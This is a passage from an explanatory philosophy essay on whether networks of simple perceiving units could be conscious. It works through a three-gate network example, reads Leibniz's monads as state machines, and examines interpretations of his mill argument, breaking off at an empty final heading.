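# Can a network of simple perceiving units be conscious?

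## What does it mean to ask whether a network of perceiving units is conscious?

A network of perceiving units is a collection of simple elements, each of which has a state, registers the states of some of the others, and changes its own state by a rule. Neuroscientists often model brain cells this way, engineers build computers from logic gates that fit the same description, and some readers of Leibniz think it also fits his monads, the simple substances that he took to underlie everything else. The philosophical question is whether many such elements, each of which does very little alone, could interact to form a conscious mind, and if so, what about them would explain it.

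"Perceiving" and "conscious" need to be distinguished first, because loose readings of them make the question trivial. If being conscious only means responding to information, any working network is conscious. If perceiving already means feeling something, a network of perceiving units contains consciousness by definition.

### Perception and experience

When a room gets cold enough, a thermostat's switch closes and the heating comes on. The thermostat perceives that the room is cold in the thin sense that the position of its switch depends on the temperature. Perception in this sense is registering or representing, whether or not anything is felt. Leibniz used the word in much this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, all monads represent the world around them, but only some are aware of what they represent.

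In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers calls a state conscious when there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase he borrows from Thomas Nagel. There is something it is like to see a deep blue, to smell mothballs or to be in pain. These states are experiences, and whatever has them is a subject.

People also call an animal conscious when it is awake, or say that someone is conscious of a fact when she can report it or act on it. Chalmers sets these uses aside because scientists know roughly how to explain them, by finding the mechanism that performs the function. He argues that experience is different by comparing it with genes. If someone accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, she has misunderstood the word "gene". But someone can accept a full account of how a brain discriminates,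 integrates and reports information and still ask why any of this is felt, without misunderstanding anything.

Daniel Dennett and others reject the argument. As Chalmers describes their view, once we have explained functions such as discrimination and report, there is no further experience to explain. If they are right, a person differs from a thermostat only in having many more functions, and more complicated ones, and whether a network can be conscious is an engineering question. Chalmers replies that experience is what a theory of consciousness sets out to explain, so a theorist cannot discard it as biologists discarded the vital spirit. This reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that experience is anything beyond the functions. But Dennett's side must still say which functions matter for consciousness, and few people would accept that a thermostat's are enough.

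It is surprisingly hard to say what the thermostat lacks. The philosopher Dan Lloyd offered small artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience, among them NETtalk, which captures distinctions between the sounds of English. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks, partly in fun, why Lloyd didn't use something even simpler, such as a thermostat. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and gives an output, and it captures the distinction between hot and cold. If we can learn something about consciousness from a model with five units, we should also be able to learn something from a model with one.

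The obvious requirements for experience are all too strong. Experience presumably doesn't require the ability to report it, since dogs and cats have experiences they cannot report. It doesn't seem to require thinking about one's own states either, since people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences. Requiring complexity doesn't help unless one can also say what the complexity has to do. Chalmers allows that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

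He also argues, independently of this, that even if these small systems do feel something, a description of their processing does not explain why, and a larger model would only add more processing. That last step needs care, because even if describing a small mechanism leaves the question open, describing a larger one might not. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on organisation will also reply that a thermostat has hardly any.

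### What "amount to" means

If a network has an experience, that fact could be related to the facts about its units in several ways, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that a physical process and consciousness occur together. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that oscillations in the cerebral cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers replied in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* that even if such oscillations do accompany experience, we still want to know why they should, which even a perfect correlation would not explain.

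Grounding is a stronger relation. Some facts ground another when they make it the case and explain why it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* gives the example of a party at Bill's house, where Bill and his friends are dancing and drinking. A party just is people doing things of this sort, so the dancing and drinking do not cause the party as some additional thing.

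The claim that a network is conscious can be modest or ambitious. The modest claim is that the right network would give rise to an experience, perhaps by a law of nature that nobody can explain further. This is compatible with the view, held by some philosophers, that the units of a brain produce and sustain a conscious mind that is separate from them and does not consist in anything they do. The ambitious claim is that no such law is needed, because the units and their interactions already make it the case that someone is having the experience, much as the guests make it the case that there is a party.

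The party is an aggregate, a collection that we call one thing although it has no unity beyond its members and their relations. If thirty guests are enjoying themselves, we do not usually think there is a thirty-first enjoyment that belongs to the party. An aggregate can have a weight, a shape and a noise level, all grounded in its members, but it is doubtful whether it can be a subject of experience. Anyone who thinks that a network has an experience of its own must explain either how an aggregate can be a subject or why the network is more than an aggregate.

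### Two forms of the question

What needs explaining depends on what the units are like to begin with.

The first possibility is that the units feel nothing, whether they are nerve cells or logic gates. Any experience the network has must then come from how its units are organised. Functionalism is the theory that makes the most sense of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes it as the view that a state is a pain or a thought because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which can be made of any material that does the job. It contrasts them with diamonds, because a different crystal would not be a diamond even if it were equally hard and clear.

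Each unit might already have some experience, however faint. We would expect this if panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of the world and present throughout it, is true. A panpsychist need not think that everything is conscious. A rock's smallest parts may each have an extremely simple experience while the rock has none. If the units do have experience, the problem is to explain how their many experiences could form a single one, rather than how experience could come from things that lack it.

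The best-known objections also divide by whether the units are taken to have experiences. Chalmers's question of why any processing should be felt is a problem for someone who starts with unfeeling units. So is the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them, because it targets the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind. A panpsychist can accept both points, having never claimed that rule-following creates experience where there was none. The panpsychist instead has to explain how the experiences of many small subjects could yield the experience of one large one, which is called the combination problem. This problem doesn't arise for a functionalist who thinks the units have no experiences to combine.

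A person can be optimistic about one form of the question and pessimistic about the other. Many people who find it absurd that an electron should feel anything readily believe that a hundred billion unfeeling cells, properly connected, produce feeling. Others find it incredible that experience should begin at some level of complexity, and conclude that it must have been there all along.

The separation is not complete, though. A panpsychist who says that brains have experience and rocks don't has to name some difference between them, and the obvious candidate is organisation. The panpsychist doesn't have to explain why organisation produces experience, but does have to explain why it unifies experience, and it is not clear that this is easier.

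### A network of three units

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) uses a network of three units, A, B and C, to illustrate integrated information theory, which identifies experiences with causal structures of a certain kind. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0) and takes input from the other two.

A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one of B and C is on. B is an AND gate, which turns on only if both A and C are on. C is an XOR (exclusive or) gate, which turns on if exactly one of A and B is on. At each clock tick, all three units update together based on their current inputs. Three units with two states each give eight possible network states, and the rules determine which state follows each one. The table lists the states in the order ABC, with the two input bits for each unit.

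| State now | A reads B, C | B reads A, C | C reads A, B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 100 |
| 010 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 101 |
| 011 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 001 |
| 101 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 111 |
| 110 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 100 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 110 |

If the network starts at 010, only B is on. A has one active input, so it turns on. B has two inactive inputs, so it turns off. C turns on because A is off and B is on. This puts the network at 101, and it then moves through 111 and 110 to 100. From there it alternates between 001 and 100 forever, with A and C taking turns and B staying off. Every starting state except 000 leads to this alternation, while 000 never changes.

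In the thin sense, each unit perceives exactly the two bits it reads. When the network is at 101, A registers that B is off and C is on, B registers that A and C are both on, and C registers that A is on and B is off. We can also measure how much a unit's present state reveals about the moment before. If A is on, at least one of B and C must have been on, which leaves six of the eight possible earlier states. *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, in the documentation for the software package PyPhi, gives the same result, with a probability of one sixth for each of the six. If B is on, A and C must both have been on, which leaves only two. By this measure, B registers more when it is on than A does when it is on.

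All of this is perception of a sort, but it does not tell us whether anything is felt. The table specifies what the network will do from any starting point, so someone who knew it could predict every future state, but they would have learned nothing that bears directly on experience. Three electrical relays could follow the table, and so could three people, each watching the other two and raising or lowering a hand by the rule. The same table describes both networks, although every person is a subject and presumably no relay is. A functionalist will point out that the people have an enormous amount of internal organisation that the table omits. That is true, but it also gives a functionalist a reason not to look for experience in a unit's reading of two bits.

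Oizumi and colleagues hold that simple systems can be minimally conscious, but even their theory requires more than registering inputs. By their calculation, A, B and C together form a system of the right kind because of how the three units' causes and effects depend on one another. On their account, a unit that took inputs from the others but sent nothing back would contribute nothing to the network's experience, however reliably it registered them. A panpsychist might think each unit has an experience, but on general grounds about what the world is like, which would apply equally if the units were disconnected.

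The state 101 illustrates both forms of the question. If A, B and C feel nothing, we have to explain how there could be any feeling when they are wired together in this pattern, or in a vastly larger one. If instead each unit feels what it reads, there are three small experiences: A's of B off and C on, B's of A and C on, and C's of A on and B off. Together these include the state of each unit twice, but no unit reads all three bits. We would still have to explain how there could be a fourth experience in which 101 appears as a whole, and whose experience it would be.

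## What did Leibniz mean by a monad, and can monads be read as computing units?

Leibniz believed that the world rests on units that perceive, but he thought a conscious subject was always a single unit, not a network of them. To model a thinking network with monads, we therefore have to change them, and some of the changes remove the features that made Leibniz think a monad could be a subject.

He set out the theory in 1714, in ninety numbered paragraphs that he neither published nor titled. Heinrich Köhler, who brought out a German translation in 1720, called the text the *Monadology*. (The "monads" of functional programming, a style of writing software, are a different thing.)

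### Why composites need simples

A monad is a simple substance, meaning that it has no parts. Leibniz argues that simple substances must exist because compounds exist, and a compound is only a collection of simples. Strickland (2020) points out in *The Monadology*, a guide to Leibniz's text, that this argument leaves a gap, because a compound might consist of smaller compounds, those of smaller ones still, and so on without end.

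In a letter to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, Leibniz argues that a collection gets whatever reality it has from its members. If the members are also collections, they must get their reality from their own members, and if this never stops, none of them has any reality. Similarly, if each person in a line borrows money from the next, nobody can pay unless someone has money of their own.

Matter cannot end the series. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can distinguish the left half of any piece of matter from its right half, however small the piece is, even if nothing could split it. So the things that end the series are immaterial and have no size or shape.

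The argument is only as strong as the comparison with borrowing. Someone who thinks that a table is as real as its parts, and that it doesn't get its reality from them, can accept endless division.

The mathematician Leonhard Euler objected that things without size could never add up to a body with size, however many of them there were. Strickland thinks that Euler misunderstood Leibniz, who did not believe that monads clump together. Leibniz used "aggregate" to mean many things that a mind treats as one because of what they have in common, as we treat sheep as a flock. The flock is one thing only because a mind groups the sheep, which exist either way.

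If a collection of monads is one thing only for a mind that groups them, then the collection's unity can't explain how a mind could be built out of monads.

### What a monad has and what it lacks

A monad contains only perceptions and appetitions. Leibniz defines a perception as the representation of many things in one thing. An appetition is the monad's tendency to pass from one perception to the next, a striving that need not be conscious.

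Leibniz holds that every monad perceives the whole universe all the time. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your mind is now representing each grain of sand on Mars, and so are the monads in your little toe. Nearly all of this perception is confused. Leibniz compares it to the roar of the sea, in which you hear all the waves but can't pick out any one. A perception is distinct to the extent that it stands out from the rest, and each monad perceives different things distinctly, from its own point of view. Leibniz also holds that no two monads are exactly alike, because two things with all the same qualities would be one thing.

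Monads also have no "windows", which means that nothing outside a monad can change what is in it. When one body acts on another, Leibniz reasons, it rearranges the other's parts or alters their motion. A monad has no parts, so nothing could act on it in this way. The argument assumes that all action is of this kind, so a critic who thinks that one simple thing could change another's state without rearranging anything has no reason to accept the conclusion. Since Leibniz also thinks that monads change continually, he concludes that the changes come from within.

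The agreement between different monads' perceptions then looks like a miracle. If a stone lands on your foot, you feel pain, although on this theory your body has done nothing to your soul. Some of Leibniz's predecessors, the occasionalists, thought that God steps in each time to produce the match. Leibniz thought this unworthy of God and proposed pre-established harmony instead. In his account, before creating anything, God considered all the possible monads and chose ones whose perceptions would correspond at every moment, though each would develop entirely by its own principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a modern but fitting metaphor when it describes the pain as having been "programmed into" the soul from the beginning.

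### Which monads are conscious

Leibniz uses human experience to sort monads into three grades. The lowest, which he calls bare monads, are always in the condition of a person who has fainted or is sleeping without dreaming. He thinks such a person's soul still perceives, because monads always perceive, but nothing in the perception stands out. Animals have souls, whose perceptions are distinct enough for sensation and memory, so a dog beaten with a stick can learn to avoid sticks. Human beings have minds, which can also reason, know necessary truths such as those of mathematics, and think of themselves as "I".

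Leibniz's word for consciousness is apperception. In one text he defines it as a monad's reflective knowledge of its own inner state, which suggests that you are conscious of a glass of water when you perceive the glass and also perceive your perception of it. This definition is hard to reconcile with his remarks about animals. He writes that a wild boar apperceives someone shouting at it, but also that a beast's soul has no more reflection than an atom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for Leibniz, animals are conscious of things around them but not of the self that has the perceptions.

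A bare monad, then, perceives in the thin sense. It is doubtful that it has experience, since its state is like dreamless sleep, and there is presumably nothing it is like to be in that state. People often call Leibniz a panpsychist because he put something like a mind in everything, but it isn't clear that he was one if panpsychism requires everything to have experience and not just perception.

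Each living body has a dominant monad, which in an animal is its soul. The dominant monad doesn't control the others, because no monad acts on another. In a letter of 1712 to the Jesuit Barthélemy des Bosses, Leibniz says that domination consists only in degrees of perception. Strickland takes this to mean that the dominant monad perceives more distinctly than any other monad in the body. A body is yours because your soul represents it more distinctly than it represents any other body. Your organs contain further living things with dominant monads of their own, whose bodies contain still others, and so on without end.

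So when a person is in pain, the subject of the pain is a single monad, her soul. Her pain is that monad's own distinct perception that something is wrong with her body. The monads in her nerves perceive too, but their perceptions don't combine to form hers, so the combination problem doesn't arise. In the mill passage, Leibniz imagines walking around inside a thinking machine and likewise says that we must look for perception in a simple substance, not in the machine. Some modern theories also identify the conscious subject with a single unit, usually one in the brain.

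It is less clear why each body should have exactly one such monad. Distinctness comes in degrees, and the definition of dominance does not rule out a tie.

### From monads to machines

A monad resembles what computer scientists call a state machine, which is always in some state and has a rule that determines its next state. Leibniz called monads "incorporeal automata", as Leckey (1997) notes in *The Computable Universe*.

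To make the comparison exact, let a monad's perception at a given time be its state, and its appetition be its transition rule. If sᵢ(t) is the state of monad i at time t, and fᵢ is its rule, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(sᵢ(t)).

The equation describes a monad without windows because no other monad's state appears on the right-hand side.

Harmony requires all the monads together to fit a single history of the world, w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on, so that each monad's state is always the world's state from that monad's point of view. If vᵢ is the function that turns a state of the world into monad i's view of it, then sᵢ(t) = vᵢ(w(t)) for every monad at every time. The rules and starting states that God chose keep the monads in harmony without any messages between them, much as two accurate clocks show the same time if someone sets them together and leaves them alone.

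This translation already loses two features of monads. A monad changes continuously, while a machine of this kind changes in discrete steps. Appetition is also a striving that brings about the next perception, whereas a transition rule only specifies which state follows which, and would be the same if nothing strove.

A monad's next state depends only on itself. The three units A = OR(B,C), B = AND(A,C) and C = XOR(A,B) are therefore not monads, because each unit's next state depends only on the other two.

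Suppose we cut the wires and want A to behave by itself as it did in the network. In the run that starts at 010 and ends by alternating between 100 and 001, A's own bit goes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. One bit of memory isn't enough to produce this sequence. A is on both one tick and four ticks after the start, but it stays on after the first and turns off after the fourth. A rule that depends only on whether A is on would give the same next value both times. A would need six internal states, as many as the whole network passes through in this run.

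Even then, A would only follow a script for its own behaviour and wouldn't represent B or C. To perceive the others as a monad does, A has to carry its own copy of the whole run. We can give it three private bits, initially set to 010, and all three rules. At each tick, it works out the next state of the entire network and displays the first bit. B and C do the same with their own copies, but B displays the second bit and C the third. An observer who saw only the displays would see the same sequence as before (010, 101, 111, 110 and so on), though no signal passes between the units.

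The two versions differ when something interferes. Suppose the displays show 100 and someone switches B on by hand. In the wired network the state is now 110, so A stays on at the next tick. In the windowless version A's private copy is still at 100, so A turns off, and the change to B never affects it. If someone had started A's copy at 000, A would have stayed off for ever while B and C carried on as usual. The units stay in step only if every starting state is right and nothing ever disturbs them, which Leibniz could rely on God to ensure.

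It is also unclear what makes the units three separate monads. Their private copies have the same contents and follow the same rules, so the units differ only in which bit they display. If the display doesn't count as an inner quality, Leibniz's principle that no two things are exactly alike implies that we have described one monad three times. A's copy would have to differ internally from the others, by representing A more distinctly than B and C. We could let A store its own bit exactly and keep only a rough summary of the other two, but then it could no longer compute the run. A monad keeps every detail in a confused form, and it is hard to say what a confused bit would be. Perhaps A could hold all three bits but be able to remember or compare only its own.

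In the windowless version, A would also go through the same states in the same order if we removed B and C, so the network would contribute nothing to any experience A had. Most people who speak of conscious networks have the opposite in mind. According to integrated information theory, for example, units must affect one another to form a conscious whole, so these three could not form one.

### Readings that change the monad

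Eric Steinhart interpreted monads as computing machines in "Structural Idealism" (1994). Other writers have kept the idea of simple perceiving units but allowed them to interact.

Leckey's proposal, from a doctoral thesis on the foundations of physics, relies on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with a state that it updates by a rule based on its own state and usually those of its immediate neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules produce stable patterns that move across the grid like objects. The three-unit network closely resembles a cellular automaton, except that each of its units follows a different rule.

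Leckey imagines one processor for every point of space. Each processor stores the laws of physics and the strengths of the physical fields at its point, and it updates the fields using information from its neighbours. The processors are not in space themselves. On this theory, nearness consists in causal relations between processors, so two processors correspond to nearby points because a change in one quickly leads to a change in the other. Leckey offers the computer as a model of how something non-spatial could underlie space, and does not claim that the universe literally runs on one.

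Leckey suggests calling the processors "materialist spatial-point monads with local windows". Like monads, they underlie space and contain the laws by which they change. Unlike monads, they take in information from their neighbours, don't represent the whole universe, and are not mental. In the materialist version that Leckey mainly develops, minds are brains, and a brain is a pattern spread over an enormous number of processors, which is the sort of thing that Leibniz said could not be a conscious subject.

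Leckey also describes how the network could be made to resemble Leibniz's monads again. The processors might work faster if each contained a model of its neighbours and could predict what they were about to do. According to some theories of consciousness, representing something means being conscious of it to some degree, so each processor would be dimly conscious of what it modelled. Such theories would presumably also make a thermostat conscious. If every processor modelled the entire universe, we could remove the connections between them and have pre-established harmony, as happened with the three units.

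Leckey rejects this last step as a huge waste of computing. Three private copies of three bits take nine bits where the wired network needed three, and n units take n² bits instead of n. His objection depends on the assumption that nature computes as little as it can, and he would like the work of simulating a system to grow only in proportion to the number of particles. Leibniz would not have been troubled, because he thought that the best possible world has as much variety as is compatible with the greatest order, and that God achieved this by having every monad mirror the same universe from a different point of view.

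*Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, a 2020 preprint by Peter Lloyd that has not been peer reviewed, might seem closer to Leibniz because it starts from the premise that only minds exist. (He is not the Dan Lloyd who proposed small neural networks as models of experience.) Peter Lloyd takes this premise from George Berkeley, so he isn't interpreting the *Monadology*, but he similarly has to explain the order in a world made only of experiences, without a brain or a physical space to hold it.

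Lloyd's units are elementary experiences. Each can vanish or copy itself along with everything descended from it. With suitable further assumptions, the copies form a grid in which each cell is either occupied or empty and neighbouring cells determine what happens next. This grid is a cellular automaton, and some cellular automata can carry out any computation. Lloyd acknowledges that he chose the assumptions to get this result. One contrived example is enough for his purpose, which is to show that a purely mental world could be computationally rich without an intelligent deity to run it.

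The power to compute anything doesn't explain why some experiences belong together in one mind, so it doesn't show that such a grid would contain minds like ours. Lloyd proposes that two experiences belong to the same mind when remembered movements connect them. For example, if you move your tongue up from your teeth, you feel the gum, and if you move it back, you feel the teeth again. He suggests that a network of such memories forms the inner space of a mind, and that the mind extends as far as that space does. Unlike a monad, which is a single thing from the start, such a mind is held together by relations among many experiences.

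Lloyd also concludes that there is only one subject. He argues that minds differ in their contents, but a subject apart from its contents has no features or location, so nothing could distinguish two subjects. Leibniz would deny that a subject is featureless, because a monad's perceptions belong to it and make it the monad it is. Lloyd's minds communicate by having some experiences in common, so when one mind alters a shared experience, the other detects the change. Leibniz would also object to this, because he held that monads have no "windows" through which one could affect another. Donald Hoffman's theory of interacting "conscious agents", with which Lloyd compares his own, also has minds that affect one another.

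The most detailed translation has a practical purpose, though it covers perception and consciousness too. Seyma Yaman Kayadibi (2025), in *Leibniz's Monadology as Foundation for the Artificial Age Score*, turns twenty propositions of the text into mathematical conditions on a score for AI memory. The memory consists of channels, which play the part of monads. Each has a recall quality x between 0 and 1, a weight w, and a redundancy R that reflects its overlap with other channels. Its penalty is

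w(1 − R) · log₂((1 + ε)/(x + ε)),

where ε is a small positive constant, and the score is the sum of the penalties. Perfect recall costs nothing, and the cost rises as recall gets worse.

Simplicity here means that dividing a channel leaves the score unchanged. If we split a channel of weight 0.6 into two channels of weights 0.4 and 0.2, with the same recall and redundancy, the total penalty is the same. But a measurement can miss parts that exist, just as cutting a cake doesn't change its total weight even though the cake always had parts.

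Kayadibi also changes Leibniz's idea of harmony, using one set of channels for the soul and another for the body and explaining their agreement by a hidden variable that drives both. The two sets are like clocks that follow the same radio signal, whereas Leibniz's monads agree because they were set to match at the start. In the condition based on the principle of sufficient reason, channels even support one another through a network of weighted influences.

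The oddest result comes from the definition of perception, under which a memory with perfect recall would perceive nothing, because the score adds up failures of recall and a system perceives only when its score is above zero. For Leibniz, by contrast, a monad never stops perceiving, and clearer perception makes it a higher monad. Apperception becomes a measure of salience, which rises as a single channel accounts for more of the total penalty. Kayadibi describes the resemblance to Leibniz as "structural rather than doctrinal", which seems right. The conditions may be useful for designing memory systems, but they provide no evidence about whether a monad, or a network of monads, could feel anything.

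### Can a machine be simple?

When we cut the wires between the three units, we gave each unit three private bits. A's copy of the run is therefore itself a small network, and we can again ask how three bits could belong to one perceiver. Leckey's processors have the same problem because he builds them from memory registers. A monad, by contrast, has no parts, even though it perceives infinitely many things.

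We could try to replace the separate bits with a single number. If we read each state of the network as a binary number, 010 is 2 and 101 is 5, and the run goes 2, 5, 7, 6, 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on. A machine with a single dial could follow this sequence without storing a separate value for B or C. Its state would have no parts, but it would be hard to find in it the many things it represents. The number 5 counts as a perception of A on, B off and C on only because of the code we used to choose the number and because the dial moves in step with the other units.

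A bare monad may represent things merely by changing in step with them, since it can't tell apart the elements of what it perceives. An animal soul can distinguish and remember some of those elements, so its state must also have internal variety.

A defender of Leibniz does better to distinguish parts from aspects. A heard musical note has a pitch and a loudness that can vary independently, but nobody could divide the note into a pitch piece and a loudness piece. A monad's state might likewise vary in infinitely many respects without having parts. A list of numbers could still describe that state, because what a list describes need not itself be a list of things. So a transition rule could describe a monad correctly, and in that sense a monad could be an automaton, as Leibniz said. A computer that someone builds, however, does have parts, because engineers let two values vary independently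 by storing them in different places.

If this is right, a program could describe everything a monad does without explaining what makes it a single subject. Functionalists will say there is nothing further to explain, because a system is one subject if its parts work together in the right way. They may be right, but they can't appeal to Leibniz, who attributed perception to monads because he thought nothing with parts could be truly one.

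## Does looking inside a machine show that nothing in it perceives?

In section 17 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we can walk into it as we would a mill. Inside, he writes, we will find only parts that push one another, and "never find anything to explain a perception". He concludes that we should look for perception in a simple substance, not in a machine.

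Leibniz enlarges the machine to answer the suspicion that parts too small to see explain its perception. He makes the same point in a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, where he says that eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would not help, because a mill and a finer machine differ only in degree. He was arguing against John Toland, who held that matter could become able to think just as it can become round. The mill also appears in the *New Essays*, Leibniz's reply to John Locke, who thought that God might have given some matter the power to think.

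Lodge (2014) points out in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that the argument does not depend on the example of a mill. The imagined visit to the mill only illustrates that a mechanical explanation must rely on the size, shape and motion of parts. Leibniz rarely says why these are not enough to explain perception, and commentators have supplied arguments that vary considerably in strength.

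### What the visitor fails to see

On the simplest reading, the visit is a search that finds nothing.

1. A visitor who inspected every part of the machine would see no perception.
2. If the machine perceived, such a visitor would see its perception.
3. So the machine does not perceive.

Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland read Leibniz this way, though Lodge thinks they have no basis for it in the text. The second premise is false, because a property of the whole need not be visible in any part. Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, repeats an analogy of John Searle's: someone small enough to walk around inside a water molecule would never come across wetness, but the molecular structure still explains why water is wet. Similarly, a visitor standing beside unit A in the three-unit network would see it go on and off, but not the alternation between 100 and 001, which belongs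 to the whole network.

Crane also thinks the argument begs the question. Materialists hold that perception consists in parts pushing one another, so a visitor who finds such parts has found what materialists predicted.

But we can explain wetness and the alternation by how the parts behave, and we may not be able to explain perception that way. Anyone who knows the rules for A, B and C can work out that the network will alternate. Leibniz argued that we would find nothing to explain a perception, which is a stronger claim than that we would not see one.

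### What mechanics can explain

1. Whatever a machine does by nature, the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts can explain.
2. Sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception.
3. So no machine perceives by nature.

Duncan (2012), in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, reads both the *New Essays* and section 17 this way. The first premise rests on Leibniz's belief that God would not create a world with inexplicable connections. The words "by nature" leave room for a miracle. Leibniz understood Locke's suggestion as an appeal to one, but he thought we should not use miracles to explain the ordinary workings of the world.

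The difficulty is in the second premise. We may lack an explanation because none exists, or only because we have not found it yet. Leibniz recognized this and wrote that "we must not deny what we do not understand", but that we may deny what is absolutely inexplicable. He gave examples of properties that a thing's nature does explain, such as the shape of an extended body, but no general test for when an explanation is impossible.

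Leibniz made a similar judgment about gravity shortly before the mill passage in the *New Essays*. He argued that matter cannot naturally attract other matter, because no one could conceive of a mechanism by which it would. As Duncan observes, Newton was right about gravity and Leibniz was wrong. Leibniz mistakenly assumed that matter has only the powers that can be explained mechanically. Duncan allows that adding further physical forces might not make perception any easier to explain, so the mistake about gravity does not prove that Leibniz was also wrong about minds.

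Leibniz's argument resembles Chalmers's claim that an account of the brain's functions would leave experience unexplained. Crane warns against treating the two as the same, because perception in Leibniz's sense need not be conscious and is closer to what we now call mental representation. This makes Leibniz's position harder to defend. Chalmers thinks that only experience is left unexplained, whereas Leibniz thinks that mechanics cannot explain even representation. Yet a thermostat seems to represent the temperature without any mystery.

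### One perceiver and many parts

Leibniz can answer that a thermostat does not perceive, because his definition of perception requires more than the thin sense does. He says that one thing expresses another when it corresponds to it in an orderly way, as a map does to a city, and he defines perception as expression by something simple. He tells Bayle that an image in a mirror comes closer to thought than anything else we can see, and that traces in the brain could be no more accurate than such an image. But accuracy does not make the mirror perceive, just as a surface never becomes a solid, however many times it is folded.

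This suggests another argument:

1. To perceive is to represent many things in one thing that has no parts.
2. Every machine has parts.
3. So no machine perceives.

Lodge, who proposed this reading in 1998 with Marc Bobro, still finds it plausible for section 17, since Leibniz defines perception only three sections earlier. Duncan objects that sections 16 and 17 are meant to support the definition, so section 17 can't assume it. Duncan thinks Leibniz used the definition to explain why machines can't perceive, but needed a different argument to persuade people of it. Toland would never have accepted the definition, so Leibniz gave him the mill argument and hoped he would agree that nothing inside the mill was of the right kind.

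Whichever reading is correct, the argument from unity needs independent support for its first premise. Leibniz appeals to experience, saying that even the slightest thought we notice in ourselves has some variety in its object. The philosopher Margaret Wilson took him to be concerned with the unity of consciousness in particular. If you see green while smelling cabbage, you have one experience with two distinguishable components, and placing the seeing in one part of the brain and the smelling in another does not explain why they belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* interprets him similarly, citing a passage from 1695 in which he says that no mass of matter, however organised, could have the true unity we call "I".

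Lodge doubts that this was the argument of section 17, because it concerns only conscious perception. It is still the version that matters most to whether a network can have experience. It gives us a reason to think that an experience is unified, but we need a further premise to conclude that the subject of the experience has no parts. Aristotle, for example, thought that a living organism was a true unity although it had many working parts.

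Blank (2010), in *On Interpreting Leibniz's Mill*, finds a possible basis for that premise in Leibniz's early writings. The parts of an extended thing lie outside one another, and each could exist without the rest. But the states of a mind are "connected", which for Leibniz means that neither of two states could exist without the other. He held that things connected in this way form one individual.

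The relays in our network are not connected in this sense, since we could destroy B and keep A. But a functionalist identifies mental states with what the relays do, and these activities are less independent than the relays themselves. While the network alternates, A turns on only because C was on, and C turns on only because A was on. This dependence is weaker than Leibniz's connection, because someone could switch A on by hand. But it means that the relays' ability to exist separately doesn't by itself show that nothing about the network is unified.

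### Acting and being pushed

Many commentators take unity to be the point of the mill argument, but Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, argues that Leibniz himself did not see it this way. On her reading, he relied on the difference between active perception and passive matter. We can put the argument like this:

1. A thing's properties are limited ways of having its basic nature, as roundness is a limited way of being extended.
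2. Matter is passive by nature, and no limitation of something passive could make it active.
3. Perception is active.
4. So perception is not a property of matter.

Lodge finds the same reasoning in several less familiar texts that mention the mill. In "On the Souls of Men and Beasts", for example, Leibniz says that bare matter involves no action, and that we therefore can't derive perception from it. Unlike Rozemond, Lodge thinks that Leibniz used this argument in some places and the argument from unity in others.

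The argument from activity depends on the view that matter moves only when something else moves it. Gravity is again a problem, because a power to attract other bodies would be an active power. If matter has such a power by nature, the second premise is false. The third premise also needs defending, since perceiving something often seems more like receiving an impression than doing something.

Rozemond finds traces of a further argument, based on the idea that perception is internal action, in which a thing acts on itself and not on something else. This test is hard to apply without first deciding what counts as one thing. Once started, the three-unit network passes from state to state with no further input, so we could say that it acts on itself. Leibniz would presumably answer that A and C act on each other, and that nothing acts on itself. That answer assumes that there are three things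 and not one, so the argument from internal action can't settle whether the network is a unity.

### Would the argument also rule out brains?

If we enlarged a brain to the size of a mill, we would find cells passing chemicals and electrical charges to one another, but no perception. So the argument seems to show that brains don't perceive either. Many people will take this as a sign that the argument is flawed.

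Leibniz accepted the conclusion. In a draft of a letter to Queen Sophie Charlotte, also from 1702, he says that we will never find the source of perception in the brain's traces or motions, whatever we suppose them to be. For Leibniz, the perceiver is the soul, a simple substance whose perceptions match the brain's motions because of pre-established harmony.

The fact that experiences vary with the state of the brain doesn't refute Leibniz, because his pre-established harmony would produce the same correlation. But someone who is more confident that brains perceive than that perceivers have no parts can conclude that one of the argument's premises is false. The mill also doesn't support the view that a brain can be conscious and a machine can't. Defending that view requires a relevant difference between cells and cogs, and Leibniz doesn't offer one.

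### Why a pair of people does not seem conscious

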